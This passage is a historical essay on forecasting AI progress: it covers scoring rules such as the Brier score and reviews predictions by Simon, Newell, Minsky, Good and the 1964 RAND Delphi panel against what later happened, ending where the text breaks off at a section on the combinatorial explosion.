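# Is AI progress predictable? Forecasts from the 1960s to the age of generative models

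## What would it mean for AI progress to be predictable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as proving a theorem or translating a letter. Its start is usually dated to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. Researchers began predicting the field's progress almost immediately, and they have continued in talks, surveys and, more recently, tournaments where forecasters compete for accuracy. Many of the dates they named have passed, so their predictions can be compared with what happened.

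AI progress is predictable if people can forecast what AI systems will do and by when, and do so more accurately than a simple rule like "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue". Some things may well be more predictable than others, so a person could be good at predicting exam scores but bad at predicting unemployment.

### Four things a forecast can be about

A 2022 tournament covered the whole range. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that 169 people made predictions about threats to humanity, including AI. Some were specialists in the subject, and others were superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions.

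Several of the questions asked for a score on a test. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark, and the tournament used MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects. A score looks like the easiest thing to forecast because it is a number. But the number depends on more than the AI system. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes it roughly as

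Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where Y is the observed score, θ the system's underlying ability and h the particular version of the test. The letters p, r and j stand for the way the testers prompt the system, the computing budget they allow it and the judge who marks the answers, and ε is noise. A change in any of these can move the score while the system stays the same. Test versions change too. MMLU's successor, MMLU-Pro, has different questions and answer options and demands more reasoning. Costa compared six systems that had taken both tests. Whether the new one merely shifted the scores or also stretched the gaps between systems depended on the mathematical scale Costa chose. A forecast of a score therefore has to fix the version and the testing procedure as well as the date.

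Other questions were about when an AI system would gain a particular ability, such as winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. (AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.) Such an ability is closer to what most people want to know about, and a public contest gives the forecaster a clear standard. But it may be a poor guide to other abilities. For example, a system can write code like an expert and still fail at elementary reasoning about physical objects.

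A third target is general human-level AI. Forecasters often call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at human level across most cognitive work, although definitions differ. Surveys tend to ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a discussion printed in Tetlock's *Edge Master Class 2015*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described being besieged by people asking what year computers would match human intelligence. He refused to answer, calling it "an ill-formed question". The 2022 tournament instead asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. That question can be resolved, but answering it partly requires predicting Bostrom's judgment. There is also no agreed measure of how close a system is to human-level AI, as Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues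 (2020) point out in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

Finally, a forecast can be about effects on the economy or society. Participants in the tournament forecast the share of people in the labour force in rich countries and the share of US economic output that comes from software and information services. These figures can stay flat for years after a new ability appears. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models and checked by RAND staff, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when large social effects begin. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster (the chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay may be shorter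 for AI. Still, because capabilities and their social effects can arrive at different times, a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" could both be right.

### What makes a forecast checkable

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* includes a 1964 prediction that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It also includes a 1972 prediction that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

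Anyone with the measurements for 2000 can mark the second prediction right or wrong, but nobody can do that with the first because "high-IQ" is undefined. A machine that does well on IQ tests and nothing else might or might not count, and the same is true of one that beats people at chess. Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s, applies what he calls the clairvoyance test. A question is ready only if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without asking what it meant.

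A checkable forecast also needs a date, because without one its author can always claim to have been early rather than wrong. Tetlock recalls a forecaster who predicted in 1992 that Russia and Ukraine would be at war by 1997 and that Russia would be particularly obsessed with Crimea. The forecast was wrong about 1997, but it clearly contained some insight, since much of what it described happened in 2014. Many predictions about AI have likewise been right about what would happen but wrong by decades about when.

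The carbon dioxide forecast has a target and a date, but no indication of confidence. A numerical probability would be clearer than words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30 percent chance of success. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) reports that they described this to President Kennedy in writing as "a fair chance". The officer who drafted the report to Kennedy later said he had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Tetlock finds that people interpret "could" or "might", used alone, as anything from about 10 to 85 percent.

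The forecast "machines will soon be good at mathematics" is too vague to check. A checkable version would be "there is a 20 percent chance that an AI system reaches the gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad, under the contestants' time limits, by the end of 2025".

### Scoring a probability

It is hard to say whether a forecast of "20 percent" was right, because the event either happens or it doesn't. One answer is to collect many forecasts and check their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau this way. The forecasters were overconfident. When they put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained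 only half the time.

Brier also proposed a score for forecasts of this kind. The software tutorial *Brier Score* defines the form common today for yes-or-no questions as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose you say there is an 80 percent chance that an AI system will pass an exam by December. You score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, with zero perfect and 1 the worst possible. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

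The squaring has a purpose, which is to make honesty the best policy. Say you face ten questions like this one, and eight of the ten events happen. By answering 80 percent each time you average 0.16. If you exaggerate and say 100 percent, you average 0.20, because the two misses cost a full point each. Timidly saying 60 percent also gets you 0.20. In general, if the true probability is p and you state q, your expected score is

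p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is uncertainty that nobody can remove. The second is the penalty for stating q instead of the true p, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

Good calibration alone is not worth much, because a forecaster who gives every coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads is perfectly calibrated. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows how to split an average Brier score into three parts: how uncertain the events were, how poorly calibrated the forecasts were, and how well the forecaster told likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who always gives the same probability gets no credit for the third part.

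### Why a score needs a baseline

In a desert where it rains one day in twenty, a person who forecasts a 5 percent chance of rain every morning will average a score of about 0.05. That is much better than the 0.16 above, but it takes no skill. MacKay therefore concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments that asked about different events. One can instead compare a forecaster with a simple baseline on the same questions.

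In an example from Brier's paper, it rained on three of ten occasions. Forecasting a 30 percent chance of rain every time would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecaster scored about 0.10. (Brier's original formula counts both rain and no rain, which doubles the scores, so I have halved them.) The forecaster's lower score is evidence of skill.

AI has no equivalent of climate records, so forecasts are usually compared with a "no change" rule, which predicts that things will stay as they are, and with a trend line. Both can be hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than either one across the 38 questions with known answers. This was partly because many of the questions, which covered climate technology and weapons as well as AI, concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. A trend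 line can also predict well. In 1995 the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, which showed a program overtaking the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count this as a rare success.

Trend lines have two weaknesses. Somebody has to choose the curve, and no curve can include inventions that nobody has made yet. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made both points in a 1963 article that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes at length. Shannon wrote that people tend to extend the past in a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially, and that they cannot foresee technology's "great and sudden mutations".

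### Why one surprise proves little

If you give an event a 10 percent chance and it happens, you get a poor score of 0.81, even though such events should happen one time in ten. Suppose 10 percent was exactly right and a rival said 40 percent. Whenever the event happens, the rival scores 0.36 and looks like the better forecaster. It therefore takes many questions to tell skill from luck. MacKay won the first football prediction tournament at the University of York's mathematics department in 2010 with back-of-the-envelope estimates, but did much worse once colleagues started using data.

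A run of surprises can be stronger evidence of poor forecasting than a single one. If you gave each of four unrelated events a 10 percent chance and all four happened, either you were very unlucky (the odds are one in 10,000) or your probabilities were too low. But one better training method can raise AI scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge at the same time, so four missed forecasts about AI may share a single cause and amount to only one miss.

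### The methods behind the forecasts

Forecasters usually have a technique in mind when they predict what AI will do, and the leading technique has changed several times. In the mid-1950s it was heuristic search, in which a program solves a problem by trying sequences of steps, using rules of thumb (heuristics) to decide which to try first. A chess program might look at captures before other moves. Heuristic search belongs to symbolic AI, the family of programs that work on explicit symbols and rules written by people.

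Expert systems, which belong to the same family, apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists to one narrow field. The National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research* dates the prototype, a chemistry program called DENDRAL, to 1965. The commercial boom came in the early 1980s.

In statistical learning, which spread through the field in the late 1980s and 1990s, programmers supply examples instead of writing the rules. The program estimates the pattern from those examples, as a spam filter does from messages that people have already sorted. Deep neural networks, a form of statistical learning, consist of many layers of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. Shannon had listed brain-like networks in 1963 as a separate approach with a long-range future. Deep networks took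 over much of the field after 2012, when one won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

Today's generative models are mostly deep neural networks too. They learn from many examples of text, images or other data to produce new ones. A language model, the kind of model that ChatGPT uses, learns to predict the next piece of a text.

The forecasts of the 1960s preceded the expert-systems boom, but popular histories often merge the two, as if researchers had promised human-level machines on the strength of hand-written expert rules. Muehlhauser, who went back to the original sources for many early predictions, places the peak of excitement about general machine intelligence between 1956 and 1973. Those hopes rested mainly on heuristic search, and they included the well-known prediction, published in 1958, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. DENDRAL existed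 by the middle of that period, but the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in *How DENDRAL Was Conceived and Born*, dates the team's recognition that it was building a "knowledge-based system" to around 1971.

The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful products for narrow jobs. Muehlhauser calls the evidence on this mixed, but it is supported by a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, which contains only three from between 1971 and 1992. All three were extrapolations of the growth of computer power and had little to do with expert systems. The collection is far from complete because its compilers searched mainly in circles they knew, so the true number for those years is probably higher.

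## What did researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expect?

The best-known early predictions about AI come from a banquet speech that Herbert Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. His listeners used mathematics to solve practical problems such as scheduling factory production. Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation in California. They published it in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

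Simon and Newell told them that such methods suit only well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most of an executive's decisions are different. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words rather than a number. Simon and Newell thought that heuristic search would let computers tackle these problems too. Their main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with J. C. Shaw to search for proofs of theorems by trial and error. One of its rules of thumb, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, was to compare the present state with the goal and pick steps that reduce the difference.

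The speech, which the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length, also mentions a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, one that played decent checkers, and one that composed music. Simon admitted that examples of successful programs were "still very few".

### Four predictions for 1967

Based on this evidence, Simon and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. They predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also expected a computer to write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements about them.

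The chess prediction is the easiest to check. In 1967 the best programs played like club amateurs. According to Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine*, IBM's computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on 11 May 1997, about 30 years later than predicted. It also won in a way that Simon had not expected. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon wanted programmers to extract the strategies of expert players and teach them to the machine. Deep Blue won mainly by examining enormous numbers of possible moves at high speed, and one of its programmers, Joe Hoane, said it was not "an artificial intelligence project in any way".

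The date when the prediction about a theorem came true depends on what counts as important and how much of the work the computer must do. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, but they had devised the argument themselves. Twenty years later a program written by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. This proof fulfils the prediction if a specialist's problem is important enough. A stricter judge might choose 2026, when AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The delay is therefore somewhere between 30 and 60 years.

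It is hard to say when, if ever, the music prediction came true. In the speech, Simon reported that a "competent judge" had found the music of the ILLIAC computer, at the University of Illinois, aesthetically interesting. By a generous standard, the prediction was already fulfilled that evening. From the 1980s, the composer David Cope's programs wrote pieces in the style of Bach that some listeners mistook for Bach's own, but critics disagreed about their worth. Simon and Newell did not specify how many critics had to approve, so their prediction fails Tetlock's clairvoyance test.

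Gigerenzer and Goldstein find that psychology took up the idea slowly. They read the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where one would expect early adopters, and found that as late as 1969 it was running no computer simulations of thinking. Its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Large numbers of psychologists began to describe the mind as a kind of computer only in the late 1970s, once they had personal computers in their laboratories. Even then, many more of them treated thought as computation than wrote their theories as programs.

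By November 1967, none of the four predictions had clearly come true. Simon and Newell gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate their Brier score. If they had been 90 percent confident, each failed prediction would have scored 0.81, while someone who predicted "no change" would have scored zero, the best possible score. It would be unfair to count four separate errors, because all four predictions rested on the belief that a method that had worked on theorems in logic would soon work on almost everything else.

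Some contemporaries objected at once, including the mathematician Richard Bellman, who wrote to the journal that had printed the speech. According to Simon and Newell's (1958) summary in *Letter to the Editor---Reply*, Bellman considered their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". He particularly disliked their statement that machines could already "think", "learn" and "create", because they had not explained what these words mean when applied to a machine. They answered that the words meant exactly what they mean when applied to people.

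Simon never took the predictions back. In his email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons. He did not explain how he had judged their success. He had a good case, at least for chess, if the only question is whether computers would eventually do these things, but in the speech he had said they would happen within ten years.

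### Any work that a man can do

In the most sweeping statement of the 1957 speech, Simon said that machines would be able to handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds, but he gave no date beyond "in a visible future". He was more definite in 1960, when he said that machines would be technically able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. People often quote this sentence as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980, but Muehlhauser went back to the original passage and doubts that it is one.

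The sentence comes from a discussion of which jobs people would still have in 1980. Simon based his answer on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it. Suppose a machine can do the work of a hundred clerks or of two bulldozer drivers. If there are too few machines for both jobs, a company gains more by putting the machine in the office and leaving a person on the bulldozer, even though the machine is better at both.

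Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work in rough and irregular surroundings, including some manual labour and operating earth-moving equipment. He also listed some kinds of problem-solving for which no program existed, and services that require people to meet face to face. He expected employees to spend somewhat less time on an organisation's daily work and somewhat more on maintaining the system that did it.

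This passage makes the forecast only partly more modest. Comparative advantage applies even if machines are better at every task, so Simon's list of human jobs does not contradict his claim about what machines would be capable of. That claim was wrong, since the computers of 1980 could not do most of the work that people did. But the passage does show that Simon was not predicting high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to be both better and cheaper than people at every task. He thought it would still make economic sense in 1980 to employ people for many things.

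### What Minsky predicted, and what *Life* printed

Marvin Minsky, who later helped found the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was another optimist. In 1961 he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and Simon's colleagues agreed. Minsky was 33 at the time, and no machine had done so when he died in 2016. His forecast is hard to mark wrong, though, because "may" could have meant almost any probability.

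Minsky was much firmer in 1967. He wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline was the mid-1990s. Minsky definitely made this forecast, and it was wrong, because computers of that time could play excellent chess but could not hold an ordinary conversation or reliably identify what was in a photograph.

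It is less clear whether Minsky made his best-known prediction. In 1970 *Life* magazine printed an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in "from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A few months after it began educating itself, the machine would reach genius level. Darrach added that other researchers thought this a little optimistic and that many of them said they would need 15 years.

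Minsky denied having said it. According to histories of the field that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal as soon as the article appeared. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, although the team was changing computers at the time and had never demonstrated anything to him. Raphael also said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

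The article contains easily checked errors. It misspells the name of the robot Shakey as "Shaky" and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It also claims that Shakey was ready to explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, though the real robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

None of this proves that Minsky was cautious in 1970. He later recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky taking this view is from 1981, and the earliest of McCarthy saying something similar is from 1977, when he gave a range of "five to 500 years". By then the field's early hopes had failed. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that when McCarthy started the Stanford project in 1963, the goal was a fully intelligent machine within a decade. The *Life*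 quotation and Darrach's line about 15 years both depend on Darrach's reporting and are poor evidence of what Minsky expected. The 1967 passage is a better guide because it is in Minsky's own words.

### I. J. Good's successive dates

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who was also a cryptologist, returned to the question several times and usually stated how uncertain he was.

In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. He was assuming that people would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Once such a machine existed, people could set it to design a better one, leading to an "explosion" in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology.

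Three years later Good named 1978 as the year when this would happen. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a small lizard, but that our ancestors had been in human form for only about a million years. Matching the lizard would therefore be the hard part. Going from there to a human baby would be expensive but feasible, and going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would cost only a few percent more. He put the price at 10 to the power of 8.7 dollars, or about 500 million dollars, give or take a factor of ten.

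In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities, and judged it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. By 1970 he put the date at 1994, plus or minus ten years.

Over 11 years, Good's central date moved back 15 years, from 1979 to 1994. The comparison is rough because a "really useful artificial brain" is a lower bar than an ultraintelligent machine. All his date ranges had run out by 2004, and nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine. His 1959 bet on the century from 1959 to 2059 looks much better. One could reasonably call a language model of the 2020s a really useful artificial brain, in which case it arrived more than 40 years after his central date of 1979 but decades before 2059.

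### Cautious estimates and the first survey

Other forecasters expected a longer wait or would not commit to a date. In his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", about people and computers working closely together, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited a study group on the future of Air Force research. The group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines could do much thinking or problem-solving of military importance by themselves. Licklider reckoned that this would leave five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and 15 years to use it, though he added that the "15 may be 10 or 500".

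The Air Force estimate has held up well if read as a date before which little would happen. Licklider's range of 10 to 500 years and McCarthy's of five to 500 were unlikely to be wrong, but they gave little help to anyone deciding what to fund. Shannon's 1963 warning that technology is subject to sudden mutations was good advice about forecasting, but it had a similar drawback because it gave no date.

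Quotations from famous people cannot tell us what the typical researcher believed. For that one needs a survey, and the earliest that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated when there would be computing systems with intelligence at the adult human level. Twenty-seven percent expected this within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

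The first 20 years ended in 1992 and the 50 years in 2022. No computer system matched an adult across the range of human thought by 2022, so 59 percent of the respondents were too optimistic. The other 42 percent may yet be right. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly over its 30 years, the median respondent expected human-level machines in about 2014. That is about 20 years later than the dates implied by Minsky's 1967 forecast and Good's 1970 forecast, and 34 years later than Simon's predicted date of 1980.

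According to Muehlhauser, most researchers had begun to realise how hard the problem was by the early to mid-1970s, so a survey in 1962 might have produced much earlier dates than the 1972 survey did. The 1972 respondents apparently did not state their confidence. Muehlhauser knows of no further expert survey on the question until 2005.

### RAND's panel on automation

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) is the nearest thing to a survey from the 1960s. The study used six panels of experts, one on automation and the others on scientific breakthroughs, population, space, war and weapons. Of about 150 people approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Roughly half were RAND staff or consultants, and the rest included the engineer Dennis Gabor, the philosopher Carl Hempel and the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

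The study used the Delphi method, which RAND had developed as an alternative to expert meetings. In a meeting, a good talker may win people over with a bad argument, members may be unwilling to abandon a view they have stated in public, and many will go along with the majority. In a Delphi study, the experts instead fill in questionnaires separately, and between rounds the organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers.

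Gordon and Helmer questioned their panels in four rounds, about two months apart. In the first, they asked each panel to propose developments that might occur in the next 50 years. In the second, panel members divided 100 percentage points among several periods for each development, according to how likely it was to occur in each period. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each person thought a development had a 50 percent chance of occurring. They then took the median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order, and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers.

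In the third round they reported where the panel agreed and asked people with very different views for their reasons. In the fourth they circulated the minority's reasons along with the majority's view and let the experts revise their estimates.

The answers to one question depended heavily on its wording. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked instead when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000. Gordon and Helmer summarized the answer to this exact question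 with the much vaguer phrase "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

The table compares some of the automation panel's medians with what happened. Gordon and Helmer give some medians as numbers and plot the others on a chart in order of date. A range in the table means that the median falls between the nearest numbers they give.

| Development | Panel's median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft and predicts their paths | 1974 | 1970s for most American airliners; still not every aircraft |
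| Automation of office work and services that displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Not in the 1970s or for decades afterwards |
| Automated looking up of legal information | 1974–1979 | 1973, when the LEXIS service opened |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | About 2016 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management, for industrial and national planning | 1979 | Partly, in tasks such as stock control and airline pricing |
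| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | Research programs in the 1970s; wide use in the 2020s |
| Widespread robot services, such as household work and refuse collection | 1979–1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners from 2002; general household robots still rare |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Mid-2020s |
| Automated highways and adaptive automobile autopilots | 1990–2010 | Driverless taxis open to the public in 2020; highways only in trials |
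| Newspapers sent electronically and printed at home | 1990–2010 | Mid-1990s, but on screens |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | Implants for a few patients since 2004; none extends intelligence |

Only a few of these outcomes have a firm date, such as the opening of LEXIS and the launch of the driverless taxi service in Phoenix, Arizona. The 2016 date for translation is a judgement. Programs had produced rough translations for decades, but that year Google switched to neural networks and the output became mostly grammatical for major languages. The date for the IQ test is also a judgement, because testers designed these tests for people and a language model may have seen similar questions in training. Medical symptoms are the hardest case. The panel was too pessimistic if a successful research program counts, but decades too optimistic if ordinary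 patients must be using the system.

Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and regretted asking for exact dates for things that develop gradually.

### How sure the panel was

Gordon and Helmer found that if a panel's median date for an event was x years away, the middle half of its answers typically ran from two-thirds of x to five-thirds of x. For an event with a median date of 2000, that meant from about 1988 to 2024. The experts on automation, science and space also named the years by which they were 90 percent confident an event would have happened, and these were typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50 percent years. On that pattern, a panel that gave the IQ machine an even chance by 1990 would have given it a 90 percent chance by about 2011.

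These margins look generous, but they were too narrow for the harder items. Take translation. A median in the late 1970s was at most 15 years away, so by the same rule even the more cautious experts, at the upper quartile, would have expected it before 1990. It took until about 2016. (The separate panel on scientific breakthroughs was more hopeful still and put automated translators between 1971 and 1975.)

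The feedback between rounds may have made the overconfidence worse. Delphi studies aim to bring opinions closer together, and for the automation questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank by about a quarter. For the IQ machine, it shrank from 40 years to 16. The third-round range extended to 2025, about when a machine reached that score, but the final range ended at 2000.

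The panelists may not have persuaded each other, however. The wording of the questions had become clearer, and the panel's membership kept changing. The automation panel returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in the four rounds, and only about 15 percent of those who took part answered all four. With so few people, two or three newcomers could shift a quartile by years.

Some respondents doubted that forecasting could work. One commented that nobody can predict the future, because it depends on discoveries and inventions not yet made. Gordon and Helmer largely accepted this, writing that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to concentrate on what one could extrapolate from the present.

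### The order in which things arrived

A forecaster who gets the dates wrong may still get the order right. The automation panel correctly expected computers to look up legal information before they could drive cars or pass intelligence tests, but it got the order of several other developments wrong.

The panel expected translation and legal look-up at about the same time, but they arrived more than 40 years apart. It put electronic newspapers near the end of its list, after the robot servants and the machine with an IQ above 150, although news reached home computers well before either. It also expected the robot servants before the IQ machine, but the IQ machine came first.

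Four of the panel's items require a computer to understand language or its surroundings: translation, medical symptoms, the IQ test and automobile autopilots. The panel's dates for them spanned up to 35 years, but all four became widely usable, or reached the stated score, within about a decade, between 2016 and the mid-2020s. The panel's errors therefore tended to be smaller for the items it expected later. It was about 40 years too early on translation, about 35 on the IQ test, and between 10 and 30 on autopilots.

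One of the panel's disagreements suggests why its members did not foresee this. The majority thought the IQ machine was at least 20 years away, but a minority expected it sooner because they thought researchers would by then have solved problems such as general pattern recognition. This minority had identified an important requirement for the machine but greatly underestimated how long it would take to meet.

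Simon's neglected 1960 passage was a better guide to household work than the panel was. Simon expected machines to have the smallest advantage over people in rough, irregular surroundings, so that people would keep doing much of the work there. More than sixty years later, people still do most of the cleaning, even though a computer can score above 150 on an IQ test.

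## Why were the 1960s forecasts too early?

Some researchers expected intelligent machines within a generation because their programs could already play games and prove theorems, which people regarded as some of the hardest things a mind can do. They assumed that the same principles would apply to thinking in general, and that larger problems would require only better rules of thumb and faster computers.

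### Chess as the core of intelligence

Early AI researchers believed that understanding how people play great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought, according to a 1983 account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes. They expected to find a few general principles in chess and apply them to everything else. Feigenbaum and McCorduck mention an obvious objection, that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play chess badly.

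Theorem proving had a similar appeal. Newell, Shaw and Simon tried their Logic Theorist on 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics, and it proved 38 of them. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes. It used a mechanical procedure suited to that branch of logic and no heuristics, or rules of thumb. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) cited this result as a sign that heuristic search was not the key to such problems. Wang's result also meant that a program could prove these theorems without any general ability to solve problems.

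The same thing later happened in chess. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy repeated a Soviet colleague's comparison of chess to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly. McCarthy expected that a program would have to recognise patterns and chess ideas, as people do, before it could play like a master. He bet £250 that a program would beat the Scottish master David Levy by 1978, and he lost. Programs reached master level in the early 1980s, mainly by searching deeper on faster machines. Engineers achieved this without learning much about the rest of intelligence.

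### From small problems to large ones

A second mistake was to assume that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser also quotes, called this the "first-step fallacy". Dreyfus had made the same point in 1965, writing that by such a standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

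One of Dreyfus's examples is Herbert Gelernter's geometry program of 1959. It proved that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and a reviewer praised it for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. Dreyfus traced the proof back to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that few experts would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines were not doing this by 1963.

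Machine translation was a more expensive example. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated a few dozen Russian sentences into English, using about 250 words and six grammar rules. Many researchers concluded that a working system was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained in 1960 that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones. The rest often required knowledge of the world. In his example "The box was in the pen", readers know the pen is a child's playpen because a box would not fit inside a writing pen. A program with only a dictionary and a grammar cannot work this out.

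In 1964, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the agencies funding machine translation research. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, chaired it. The committee's 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

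*ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) summarises the committee's evidence on machine translation. From its own experiment, the committee assumed that people took about twice as long to read raw machine output as a good human translation. After eight years of work, the Georgetown team still needed people to correct its program's output, and correcting it took slightly longer and cost more than translating by hand. The committee also found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month. The committee's verdict was therefore partly about economics, and it considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian.

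ALPAC printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration alongside the output of four later systems and said the older ones were easier to read. Hutchins considers this comparison unfair, because the 1954 program handled only sentences that its makers had chosen, whereas the later systems worked on unprepared text. The choice of sentences is also why the demonstration had misled people. Pierce wrote in a statement accompanying the report that work with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive" and that the real problems appear only when the grammar and dictionary exceed a certain size. He recommended that the government keep funding basic research on language with computers.

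Substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about 20 years. Soon after the report appeared, Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that only a few institutions, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA, still had projects.

### The combinatorial explosion

One reason small successes did not scale up is that the number of possibilities in a search multiplies at every step. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion.

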